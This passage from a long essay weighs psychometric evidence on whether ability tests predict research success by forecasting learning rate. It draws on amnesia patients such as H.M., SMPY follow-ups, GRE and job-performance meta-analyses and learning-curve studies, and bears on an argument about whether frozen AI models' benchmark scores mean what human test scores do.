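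People can also perform well by relying on memorised techniques. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder described two programming students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that AI models were like the first student, only more so, because their developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train the models on all of them.

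If a student with 10,000 hours of practice and another with 100 began at the same level and now have similar scores, the second has improved about a hundred times as much per hour. But we can't tell from the total hours how many each student needed. The first may also have been very good after 100 hours and spent the other 9,900 getting from there to the top. We would need that student's early scores to know.

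The second student's earlier experience also matters, since someone with ten years of mathematics would learn much more from 100 hours of programming. Patel asked what this student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and recalled a fellow undergraduate who did. Patel then suggested that pretraining might resemble the 10,000 hours, with the practice already somewhere in the data, but Sutskever doubted that pretraining has any human equivalent. Neither cited data on programmers' careers, so the example illustrates premise 1 but isn't evidence for it.

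### People who keep their knowledge but learn slowly

Stronger evidence comes from patients with damage to the *hippocampus*, a structure deep in each temporal lobe of the brain. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M., whose epilepsy had left him unable to work. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that nineteen months after the operation, H.M. gave the date as March 1953. He also denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had just been talking to a doctor.

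His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and he showed no loss of reasoning on a large set of tests. His *memory quotient*, a score that averages about 100, was 67. He scored zero on learning pairs of unrelated words, and repeated practice didn't help.

Scoville and Milner also give both scores for four other patients:

| Patient | Tissue removed from the temporal lobes | IQ | Memory quotient |
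| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H.M. | Both sides, 8 cm back from the tips | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Both sides, about 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | Both sides, about 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | Both sides, 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | One side only, 9 cm | 93 | 90 |

D.C., M.R. and I.S. had almost the same IQ, but their memory quotients ranged from 70 to 125. Based on IQ alone, we would have expected them to learn equally well. Such predictions work for most people because most people have an intact hippocampus. These are only a few patients, and several had severe mental illness, but the gap in their memory quotients is far too wide to be explained by chance variation in test performance.

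H.M. could still learn some kinds of task. Milner later found that he improved from day to day at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised. So a person can learn one kind of task at a normal rate and another hardly at all.

A test can reveal this kind of damage if it includes material from after the injury. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes a patient, PS, who suffered hippocampal damage at 40. PS did fairly normally on vocabulary and general knowledge, most of it decades old. She did worse than other people on words that entered the language and people who became famous after her injury.

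*Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1997) describes three patients who suffered similar hippocampal damage early in life: one at birth, one by age 4 and one at age 9. All three had great trouble remembering everyday events. Yet they attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were average or slightly below. In a later group of 18 such patients, the mean IQ was 95 and the mean memory quotient was 61.

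One of these patients, Jon, knew slightly more general knowledge than a group of eight undergraduates. When researchers taught them all new facts, the undergraduates needed three rounds to recall them reliably, while Jon could recall only half of them after six rounds. Jon had presumably reached a normal level of knowledge through years of repetition, since television news and newspapers repeat the same facts many times. A scientist, however, may have to learn from an experiment that happens only once.

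Jon's disadvantage also depended on when the researchers measured it. Twelve weeks after the first lesson, he recalled 17 percent of its facts. The undergraduates had learned the facts quickly but forgotten many of them, and recalled 20 percent. The teaching method seemed to matter too. In one experiment, three patients read and heard short texts, answered questions from memory after each round, and levelled off at about 35 percent. In another, four patients watched videos based on the same texts and practised with multiple-choice questions. They later recalled 85 percent when asked the questions without the choices. The videos may account for some of the improvement, but a single figure for these patients' learning speed would be misleading.

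### The child and the expert

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, treats the separation between learning and competence as a general principle. Drexler observes that we call children intelligent because they can learn, and experts intelligent because they can perform. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, we would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. Learning and competence normally go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them, because each version they release can be a fixed piece of software.

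D.C. came close to being Drexler's expert. He was a doctor who could still describe his medical training in detail, but after six weeks in a hospital he believed he had arrived the night before. He might have been able to diagnose a patient in one sitting, but he could hardly have followed an illness for a month. Competence without learning is most useful on problems small enough for the expert to keep in mind. A frozen model can keep a great deal in its context window, and its harness can save notes, so it is much less limited than D.C. was.

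Testers also judge children by competence, but they allow for age. In early intelligence tests, a child's score was their mental age divided by their actual age, multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. This ratio roughly measures a child's average rate of learning. Anastasi regards growth curves, which plot test scores over childhood, as learning curves for which nobody knows exactly what experience produced the improvement. A language model's closest equivalent to age is the amount of data it was trained on, and benchmark scores don't normally allow for that.

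Drexler also argues that the ability to learn is a capability like any other. A program that writes a better program has produced a new skill without changing itself. Developers can pool the experience of many copies of a system, train an improved version and distribute it to everyone. Premise 3 could therefore be true of each model even if the company that trains the models learns quickly from their work. The company's learning would help the next version more than a project already under way.

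### Why the difference is one of degree

These cases are unusual. Skill and learning ability are usually hard to separate because each contributes to the other. A child who learns to read has gained a skill and can then learn history and chemistry from books. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom listed reading comprehension, attention and study skills among the things students need before they start a course. Schools can teach all of these, so knowing how to learn is partly an accumulated skill. Anastasi also cites research on chess and physics problems, in which a major difference between experts and novices was the experts' large, well-organised store of knowledge.

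If knowledge speeds up learning enough, the curves of A and B will never cross. Suppose each improves by 10 percent for every ten hours of practice, instead of by a fixed number of points. After 50 hours, A has gone from 80 to about 129 and B from 40 to about 64. A's lead has grown from 40 points to 64, and a test on the first day would have ranked them correctly for every later point. How well one early test predicts later rankings therefore depends on how starting levels and slopes are related in the group being tested, and researchers have to measure both to find out.

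Robert Ebel's view that aptitude is mainly relevant knowledge fits the second version of the example, but knowledge helps a learner only if the learner can also form new memories. H.M. had finished high school and knew plenty of words, but he could not learn to pair them. Jon knew more than the undergraduates but learned more slowly. A test of knowledge may not detect that someone lacks the ability to form new memories.

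Single test questions raise the same difficulty. Suppose students have to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in an exam. One student has never seen the problem, notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101, counts 50 such pairs and answers 5,050. Another remembers the answer from a book. Both get full marks, although the first had to reason and the second only had to remember.

An examiner can tell them apart by changing the question to the sum of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 99. The pairing idea still works and gives 1,683, but the remembered answer no longer helps. A third student, who remembers a formula for adding the numbers from 1 to *n*, can take *n* as 33 and multiply the result by 3. That takes some reasoning, but less than discovering the method. What a question measures depends on how much it differs from what the test-taker has already seen, and an examiner who doesn't know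 the test-taker's history can only guess how much that is.

### Two names for the same thing?

Psychologists have argued for a century over whether aptitude and achievement tests measure different things. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, thought the two labels misled people. He used the term *jangle fallacy* for the mistake of assuming that two words must refer to two things when they mean the same thing. The opposite mistake, the *jingle fallacy*, is using one name for things that differ. Kelley's example was "college student", which may mean someone studying full time on campus or someone taking an extension course.

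Kelley estimated that intelligence and school achievement overlap by at least 90 percent, which left at most a tenth of each to distinguish them. He considered it absurd to sort a whole class of pupils by the difference between the two.

A calculation shows why such differences are unreliable. Suppose an aptitude test and an achievement test have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.95 with a second version of itself. Both are excellent tests by this standard. If their scores are equally spread out, the share of the variation in the *difference* between them that reflects a real difference between pupils is

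(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5.

The other half is chance, so a teacher who picked out the pupils with the largest gaps would pick many who just happened to have a good day on one test and a bad day on the other.

Anastasi adds that even a real gap may not reflect unused potential. If a school predicts children's reading from a test of shapes, the children who are better with shapes than with words will look like underachievers. David Lohman repeated her advice to speak of "developed" ability in a 2005 issue of HMH's *Cognitively Speaking*, a newsletter about an ability test for schools. He also noted that all abilities respond to practice, even those used in the simplest reaction-time tasks.

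Test makers gradually moved away from the word "aptitude." In 1982 the board in charge of the Graduate Record Examinations, which American universities use to select graduate students, renamed its Aptitude Test the General Test. The sociologist Christopher Jencks argued that the word "aptitude" led high school students to take their courses less seriously, because they thought university entrance depended on something else.

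Others think the critics went too far. The Carnegie Foundation's *Aptitude, Ability, and Achievement* argues that anyone who denies that aptitude exists has to explain away Mozart and the many child prodigies in chess and mathematics. It also holds that the verbal reasoning measured by the SAT, the American university entrance test, differs from what a geography or French test measures. On this view, aptitude and achievement are different, but psychologists have been unable to build tests that show the difference.

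Both sides can be right, because Kelley's estimate was about schoolchildren. Most children can remember new facts and have had several years of similar lessons, so those who learn faster usually know more, and two tests with different names will rank them in much the same order. Kelley accepted that a few individuals differ in the two traits, and H.M. was an extreme example. Drexler's complaint about the word "intelligence" is in effect that it invites the jingle fallacy, since developers can build systems that are competent but do not learn.

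To apply Kelley's 90 percent to language models, we would need evidence that the models with the highest scores also learn fastest. In the chess experiment by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 started at very different levels but gained about the same amount.

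## Do tests of human ability predict research success by forecasting learning?

Tests of human ability predict research success, but it is harder to establish that they do so by forecasting how fast people will learn, as premise 1 holds. High scorers may also do better because they have a head start in knowledge or better schooling, or because research directly uses the reasoning they showed on the test.

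### Scores at 13 and careers decades later

Some of the best evidence that early scores predict research careers comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971 and follows more than 5,000 people. Most entered through American talent searches, in which children of about 13 took the SAT, the university entrance test. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the SAT was hard enough to tell the most able children apart because it was meant for older students. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, add that if the same people had taken the SAT at 17 or 18, nearly all would have clustered at the top of the score range.

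Testing people early also makes the score more informative about learning. Most 13-year-olds haven't taken the high school mathematics courses that the usual test-takers have, so a child who does well must have already learned the material or worked out much of it during the test. As with the old ratio of mental age to actual age, reaching the same level in fewer years suggests faster learning. However, the score doesn't show how much help the child had at home.

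In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed up two groups of these children four decades later. They found that 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. Together, the participants had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books, and obtained 681 patents and $358 million in grants.

Differences in score predicted later achievement even among these children. The top 1 percent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent, into four groups by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, people in the highest group were more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a scientific publication or a patent. The lowest group still did far better than the general population, in which about 1 percent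 of people hold a patent. Medical Xpress (2007) reports that half of the top scorers had a doctorate by age 33, compared with 30 percent of those who had scored closer to 500 on the SAT. About 1 percent of Americans earn a doctorate.

Lubinski and Benbow also give results for two groups of children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning. One group came from SMPY and the other from a similar programme at Duke University.

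| Outcome about three decades later | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |

These rates are very high, but most of the group did not become academic researchers. Many went into medicine, law or business, and one person in the Duke group earned more than $100,000 a year playing poker. A lack of publications therefore doesn't mean someone tried research and failed.

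The kind of ability people had also helped to predict the kind of work they did. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes a follow-up of 2,409 participants, in which people with different patterns of ability took different creative and career paths. Researchers had also tested a group of 563 on spatial ability, such as imagining how an object looks when it turns. By age 48, 160 of the group had a patent or a refereed publication. SAT scores accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in the type of work these people had produced, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18 percent.

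A high SAT score may help a child get into a better university, but that can't fully explain the pattern. Lubinski and Benbow report that the pattern remained similar when researchers allowed for people's level of education and the quality of their university. The comparison doesn't show whether the higher scorers learned more from the same education or were better at reasoning throughout.

### From ability to knowledge to performance

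Psychologists who study work, notably John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, have proposed a more specific explanation, in which general mental ability helps people learn their job and that knowledge makes them perform well. For example, a bright new mechanic can't do much of the work on the first day, but soon learns what each engine noise means.

Researchers test such accounts with *path analysis*. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and estimate a *path coefficient* for each arrow, which is the expected change in the effect, in standard deviations, when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes in the diagram stay the same. Suppose the path from ability to knowledge is 0.5, the path from knowledge to performance is 0.6, and the direct path from ability to performance is 0.1. The indirect effect of ability on performance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding the direct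 effect gives a total of 0.4, so three quarters of the total effect goes through knowledge.

*Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) applied the method to four studies with 1,474 people in total. It examined experience, job knowledge, supervisors' ratings and *work samples*, in which people are scored while carrying out part of the job. A later review, *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001), reports that this study and others like it similarly found that ability had its strongest direct link with job knowledge, and that job knowledge had the strongest link with performance. The direct link between ability and performance was weaker than the indirect link through job knowledge.

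In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) used Hunter's data on 3,372 people to calculate a substantial average correlation of 0.50 between ability and knowledge. But path analysis can't establish the direction of causation. If researchers measure ability and knowledge at the same time, some of the knowledge may date from before the job. A written knowledge test may also partly measure skill at taking written tests.

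A study of military pilots avoids some of these problems because it followed people through their training. In *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, Ree, Carretta and Teachout analysed records of 3,428 officers on a 53-week course. The records included scores for ability and knowledge of flying from before the course, classroom grades, and ratings from check flights. Ability affected how much the officers learned in class, which in turn affected how well they flew. Earlier knowledge of flying helped on the first check flights but had little effect on later classroom learning. This is close to what premise 1 describes, though over one year rather than a research career, and for a skill with a fixed syllabus.

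### How strong is the prediction?

Researchers disagree about how well ability tests predict job performance. For many years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter (1998), *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology*. That figure came from Hunter's analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used. The average correlation in the data was 0.28, and Hunter made two corrections that raised it to 0.51.

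The less controversial correction is for errors in measuring performance. Most of the studies used supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings would have a correlation of 0.60, which is called their reliability. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36, an estimate of the correlation with ratings free of such errors.

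The other correction is for *range restriction*, which occurs when the people in a study differ less than the people the test is meant for. Suppose eight applicants score 1 to 8 on a test. If an employer hired them all, their performance ratings, from the lowest scorer to the highest, would be 3, 2, 5, 1, 6, 7, 4 and 8. The correlation between test scores and performance would be 0.67. If the employer hires only the four highest scorers, the correlation among them is 0.23, because the low scorers who would have done badly are missing. The lower correlation makes the test look less useful for choosing among the eight applicants than it is.

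Now suppose the employer ignores the test and hires after an interview, taking the applicants who scored 1, 3, 7 and 8. The correlation among these four is 0.70, about the same as for the whole group. This is *indirect* range restriction, which occurs when an employer selects on something other than the test. It has little effect on the correlation unless the other method picks almost the same people as the test would.

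Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that Hunter overlooked how much it matters whether employers selected people on the test itself. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of test scores among those hired is 60 percent of the spread among applicants. If the employer instead hires the top 30 percent on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread falls only to 90 percent. In Hunter's data, nobody was hired because of the test. About 80 percent of the studies tested existing employees, and in the others the employers never saw the scores. Yet Hunter estimated that the spread had fallen to 67 percent. Sackett and colleagues calculate that this could happen only if employers had selected people on something that correlated at least 0.8 with the test, which they find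 implausible.

They dropped the correction, included jobs of all levels of complexity, added two European reviews, and got a new estimate of 0.31. Their paper also criticises some of their own earlier work, which had used the same kind of correction. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then looked only at studies from this century. In 153 samples with 40,740 people, the average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

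Other psychologists think the revision went too far. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) argues that missing data on applicants doesn't mean there was no restriction. It proposes estimating the restriction from national figures, with the assumed spread reduced by about 10 percent because applicants for one job differ less than the whole workforce does. It also cites reviews in which tests predicted performance about equally well in studies of applicants and of employees, which suggests that both groups were restricted to a similar degree.

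The choice of spread makes a moderate difference. Oh and colleagues cite an average spread of about 70 percent for cognitive tests, which would raise the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.42 by the simplest correction formula. But *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reports another estimate for Hunter's test, 88 percent, which would raise it only to about 0.35. The test would then account for 18 or 12 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 10 percent without the correction.

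Cucina and Hayes raise a different objection, which matters more for premise 1. Supervisors' ratings may miss much of what ability contributes. When Cucina and Hayes reanalysed Hunter's data from other tests, ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work, even without a correction for range restriction. In a large US Army project, ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, and above 0.6 with measures of technical skill that included hands-on and knowledge tests. So an ability test may predict fairly well whether someone can do a task, even if it is a poor predictor of their supervisor's opinion of them.

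If ability tests mainly forecast learning, they should be especially good at predicting success in training. Hunter found correlations of 0.54 with training success and 0.45 with job proficiency. His training figure was similarly corrected for range restriction, but Cucina and Hayes cite results from other methods that are still high. The correlation was about 0.55 for 26,097 people in ten Navy training schools, and a military entrance test correlated 0.44 with final grades for 224,048 people. Both correlations are well above the revised figures for job performance, which fits premise 1.

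However, the revised figures come from supervisors' ratings. Training grades are usually more reliable, and they often come from written exams that resemble the ability test. The correlation of 0.49 with hands-on tests is about as high as the correlations with training. The evidence shows that ability tests predict learning, but not that they predict it better than they predict skilled performance.

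### What the graduate school tests measure

Graduate students are more comparable to researchers. The Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) include a general test of reasoning and, for some fields such as physics and psychology, a test of subject knowledge. The general test depends less on what a student has already studied, so it might seem the better guide if universities mainly needed to predict how well students would learn.

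Kuncel and colleagues combined 1,753 samples, with 82,659 graduate students in all, and found the opposite. For nearly every outcome, the subject test was the best predictor. Their correlations, with corrections where the data allowed, are in the middle three columns of this table:

| Outcome | General test, verbal | General test, quantitative | Subject test | Quantitative, at equal subject scores |
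| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate grades | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Comprehensive exams | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Publications and conference papers | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Citations | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The last column is not in their paper, but follows from their figures. It is a path coefficient for the quantitative test, comparing students with the same subject score. The quantitative and subject tests have a correlation of 0.55 with each other, so for grades the calculation is

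(0.32 − 0.55 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ 0.14.

This is a rough version of the comparison premise 1 calls for, between people who knew the same amount when their training began. Among students with equal subject knowledge, those with higher quantitative scores earned better grades and ratings, and other researchers cited their work more. But they were not more likely to finish, and they did not produce more papers. The calculation combines correlations from different groups of students, so small differences mean little. All the citation data and most of the publication data came from one 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships.

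The success of the subject tests looks like a problem for premise 1, but it has several explanations. Kuncel and colleagues point out that students who already know more would do better in exams and write better dissertations even if they learned nothing new, and that they also have a better framework for absorbing new material. A high subject score may also reflect an interest in the field, which could explain why subject scores were by far the best predictor of finishing the degree. The researchers couldn't separate these effects with their data.

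A high subject score can also be evidence of fast learning if the students being compared have taken similar courses. That inference doesn't work for someone who has never studied the subject. Kuncel and colleagues therefore consider the general test most useful for students who are changing fields, because ability predicts how much of the new subject they will learn.

Evidence from undergraduates also suggests that ability tests predict more than a head start. *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn about the Relationships among the SAT, Intelligence and Achievement* reports that students with higher SAT scores take more advanced courses within their degree, even after accounting for credit from university-level courses they took in high school. They may do so because they learn faster, though ambition would have the same effect.

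Later studies have generally found weak links between GRE scores and completing a doctorate or publishing, and in some samples the students with lower scores did better. GRE scores are more strongly linked to grades. *The validity of the graduate record examination for master's and doctoral programs* (2010) drew on nearly 100 studies and about 10,000 students, and found that the scores predicted grades and faculty ratings well for both master's and doctoral students.

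Range restriction may explain part of the weakness, since most studies include only the students a university admitted. Admissions committees can also distort the results by letting an applicant's strengths make up for shortcomings. Suppose a department admits applicants with low GRE scores only if they have already done excellent research. Its low scorers will then be unusually good researchers, so scores may appear unrelated or even negatively related to research success among its students, even if higher scorers would do better in the whole pool of applicants. But these are only possible explanations, and data this weak can't give premise 1 much support.

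Even a small correlation can help with selection. Kuncel and colleagues imagine a programme that admits one applicant in ten, where half of all applicants would do satisfactory work. If the programme chose at random, 50 percent of its students would be satisfactory. A test with a correlation of 0.10 would raise that to 57 percent, and a correlation of 0.41 would raise it to 78 percent. So the GRE might be worth using even though it leaves most of the variation between students unexplained.

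### Whether experience closes the gap

The explanations also make different predictions about experienced workers. If high scorers only learn a job sooner, others should catch up, and the test should predict performance less well as people gain experience. If high scorers keep learning faster for many years, the performance gap between them and others should widen. If the test measures reasoning that the work always requires, the gap should stay about the same.

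Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, examine the role of cognitive ability in expertise while accepting that specialised knowledge and skill contribute substantially. Among 10,088 people in 31 US military occupations, the relationship between entrance test scores and job performance was nearly the same regardless of length of service. The performance gap between high and low scorers neither closed nor widened much with each extra year in the job.

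This result fits direct reasoning best, but it doesn't rule out a role for learning. High scorers could have gained their lead in initial training, before anyone measured their performance. Some people could have caught up while others pulled further ahead, leaving the average gap unchanged. Poor performers may also have left, so the experienced group might not show how everyone would have performed with experience. Most military jobs require a limited amount of learning, whereas a scientist may have to master new methods throughout a career.

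A constant gap still counts against a strong version of premise 1. If ability scores mainly identified fast improvers, like B in the earlier example of two learners, we would expect the scores to predict performance increasingly well over the years. Instead, they seem to identify people who do better early and stay ahead by a similar amount.

### Learning, reasoning and opportunity

The evidence that tests forecast learning is strongest for structured training, where ability scores correlate with training success at 0.44 to 0.55 and account for about 20 to 30 percent of its variation. The pilot study shows that this learning then affects performance. In graduate school, learning contributes less to what the tests predict. Quantitative scores correlate with grades at 0.32, but 0.18 of that goes through subject knowledge that students already had. Unless that knowledge also helped them learn,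 at most 0.14 can reflect faster learning after they enrolled, and direct reasoning accounts for part of that 0.14. No correlation with the number of publications remains after subtracting the part that goes through subject knowledge.

The case for direct reasoning rests mainly on hands-on work and on the military results. Research also involves tasks that resemble test questions, such as finding the flaw in a proof or deciding what an odd measurement implies. Hunter found that ability tests predicted performance better in more complex jobs, with correlations of 0.39, 0.50 and 0.56 for low, medium and high complexity. These figures include the disputed correction, but the upward trend is still informative. However, it fits both explanations, because complex jobs require both more reasoning and more learning. The correlation of 0.49 with hands-on tests is an upper limit on what direct reasoning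 explains there, because the workers also had to learn how to do the work.

Opportunity, interest and persistence clearly affect research careers, but it is hard to say how much of a test's predictive power comes from them. Lubinski and Benbow describe two 25-year studies of gifted students. Among students of similar ability, those who had received more accelerated education, such as early entry to advanced courses, later had more scientific publications. Families and schools that can offer such opportunities may also raise children's test scores. However, most of these students were not randomly assigned to faster courses, so the more determined ones may have sought them out.

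Interest and effort also distinguish people whose scores are similar. Researchers surveyed 714 doctoral students in leading American science and engineering programmes and followed up with them at age 50. As students, they were spending about 50 hours a week on study and research. Those who became leaders in their fields had been more interested in science and less interested in other things, and had devoted more time to their careers. Tests of ability aren't designed to measure interest or effort, but they may partly reflect both, since a child who loves mathematics will practise it. Subject tests probably reflect them more.

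These explanations overlap too much to divide a test's predictive power exactly among them. A child who reasons well, for example, learns more from each lesson, enjoys the subject more and gets a place in a better class. Even together, they leave most differences unexplained. A correlation of 0.31 leaves about 90 percent of the variation in job performance to other causes and chance, and the subject test's correlation of 0.24 with citations leaves about 94 percent.

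So premise 1 is supported if "partly" means a modest part and success includes completing the training that research requires. The evidence that test scores forecast research *output* through later learning is much weaker. This affects how much the premise can support the argument about AI. If a person's score predicts good research because it measures reasoning that research uses directly, a model's score might do so for the same reason, even if the model can't learn. The person's score has an advantage over the model's only to the extent that it predicts research success through later learning. To estimate that extent, we would need to measure how fast people with different scores learn.

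## Do people differ in how fast they learn?

Premise 1 is true only if people learn at different rates and their test scores track those rates. In 1946 the psychologist Herbert Woodrow argued against the common idea that intelligence is the ability to learn. He had found that people improved by different amounts when they practised a task, but how much they improved was only weakly related to their intelligence scores.

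*Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2009) lists Woodrow's work among several early studies that found a weak relation or none between learning and intelligence. Kaufman and colleagues think these studies used learning tasks that were too easy to require complex thought.

### Easy tasks and unreliable gains

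Kaufman and colleagues gave 169 students aged 16 to 18 two memory tasks. In the easier one, students learned 30 pairs of words. In the harder one, they saw ten words, each linked to three others, and pressing A, B or C determined which of the three appeared. Both tasks had four rounds of study, each followed by a test out of 30. The researchers also estimated each student's general mental ability (*g*) from tests of verbal reasoning, pattern completion and mental rotation.

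The correlation between *g* and scores on the later tests was about 0.3 for both tasks. Multiplying each correlation by the spread of scores gives the lead, in words recalled, that we would expect for a student one standard deviation higher in *g*:

| Test | Harder task: average score | Harder task: lead | Easier task: average score | Easier task: lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
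| 2 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 2.7 | 25.8 | 1.7 |

The more able students' lead grew with practice on the harder task but shrank after the second test on the easier one, probably because many of them were approaching the maximum score. Between the first test and the last, a student one standard deviation higher in *g* gained 2 more words on the harder task but only 0.4 more on the easier one. Results from the easier task alone might have seemed to support Woodrow's view.

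Kaufman and colleagues also found that learning on these tasks helped predict *g* even after they accounted for processing speed and *working memory*, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. But the students came from one selective college, and correlations of 0.3 are modest.

Woodrow's results had another weakness. He relied on *gain scores*, which subtract a person's first score from their last, and chance affects both. The earlier formula for the difference between an aptitude test and an achievement test also applies here. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.90 with a second version of itself, and scores before and after practice have a correlation of 0.85. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, the share of the variation in gains that reflects real differences in improvement is

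(0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.33.

If the true correlation between ability and improvement were 0.5 and gain scores had a reliability of 0.33, the observed correlation would be only about 0.5 × √0.33 ≈ 0.29, even with a perfect measure of ability. Chance alone can also make weak starters look like fast learners. For example, a student who sleeps badly before the first test starts low and then appears to improve a lot.

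If practice changes people's ranking so much that the two sets of scores have a correlation of only 0.50, the reliability of the gains rises to 0.8. Gain scores are least reliable when people keep roughly the same order, which is also when they differ least in how much they improve.

### Measuring every practice problem

Researchers can estimate the slope better by recording performance throughout practice. *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* recommends making the whole learning curve the main outcome of a study, because a slope drawn through two tests is much less informative.

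The largest study of this kind, *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students in 27 datasets. The students were using educational software in mathematics, science and language courses, from late elementary school to college. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, the researchers had hoped to find fast learners and work out what others could learn from them.

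They counted practice separately for each small skill, which they call a *knowledge component*. For example, a student who works from left to right will get 2 × 8 − 30 right but 30 − 2 × 8 wrong. The second problem requires knowing the order of operations, so it may belong to a different component. Each time a student practises a component is an *opportunity*, and an answer counts as correct only if the student gets it right on the first try without a hint.

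The researchers then fitted a *logistic growth model*. If *p* is the probability that a student answers correctly and *n* is the number of earlier opportunities, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (*a* + *a*_student + *a*_skill) + (*b* + *b*_student + *b*_skill) · *n*.

The left side is the *log-odds* of a correct answer, which is 0 at 50 percent accuracy, 1.39 at 80 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. On this scale, a rise from 80 to 90 percent counts about twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60, which makes sense because mistakes become harder to eliminate as they become rarer. The first bracket gives the starting level, which is an overall average plus adjustments for the student and the skill. The second bracket gives the slope in the same way. Premise 1 depends on *b*_student, which is how much faster or slower than average a student improves.

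The typical student began at about 65 percent, even though lectures or reading had usually come first, and gained about 0.09 log-odds per opportunity. At 65 percent accuracy, that is roughly 2 percentage points. The researchers defined mastery as 80 percent accuracy and calculated how many opportunities different students would need to reach it:

| How the students differ | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
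| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In starting accuracy (55, 66 and 75 percent) | 13.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| In learning rate | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Students who started at a low level needed more than three times as much practice as those who started at a high level, but slow learners needed only one more practice opportunity than fast learners.

The model could detect differences in slope when the researchers simulated students with very different learning rates. In the real data, the gap between quickly and slowly learned skills was about seven times as large as the gap between fast and slow students. Students differed more in the language courses, perhaps because language involves memorising more arbitrary facts. In mathematics, a student who lacks one piece of background knowledge may find another way to understand an example.

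Koedinger and colleagues conclude that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn, and that with enough good practice "anyone can learn anything they want". Their data come from students learning in what they call favourable conditions, with software that gives immediate feedback, explains mistakes and offers hints. The results don't show whether students would learn at similar rates without that help.

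### Two further studies

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, repeated the analysis with 821,890 answers from more than 15,000 students. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia, the mathematics software the students used. Across six topics, mostly in geometry, they again found large differences in starting level and small ones in learning rate.

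Their estimates imply that a student at the 75th percentile of learning rate improved only about 4 percent faster than one at the 25th on the area of composite figures, but about 30 percent faster on the parts of quadrilaterals. Simpson and colleagues caution that the model is new and that some of its other estimates were surprisingly imprecise.

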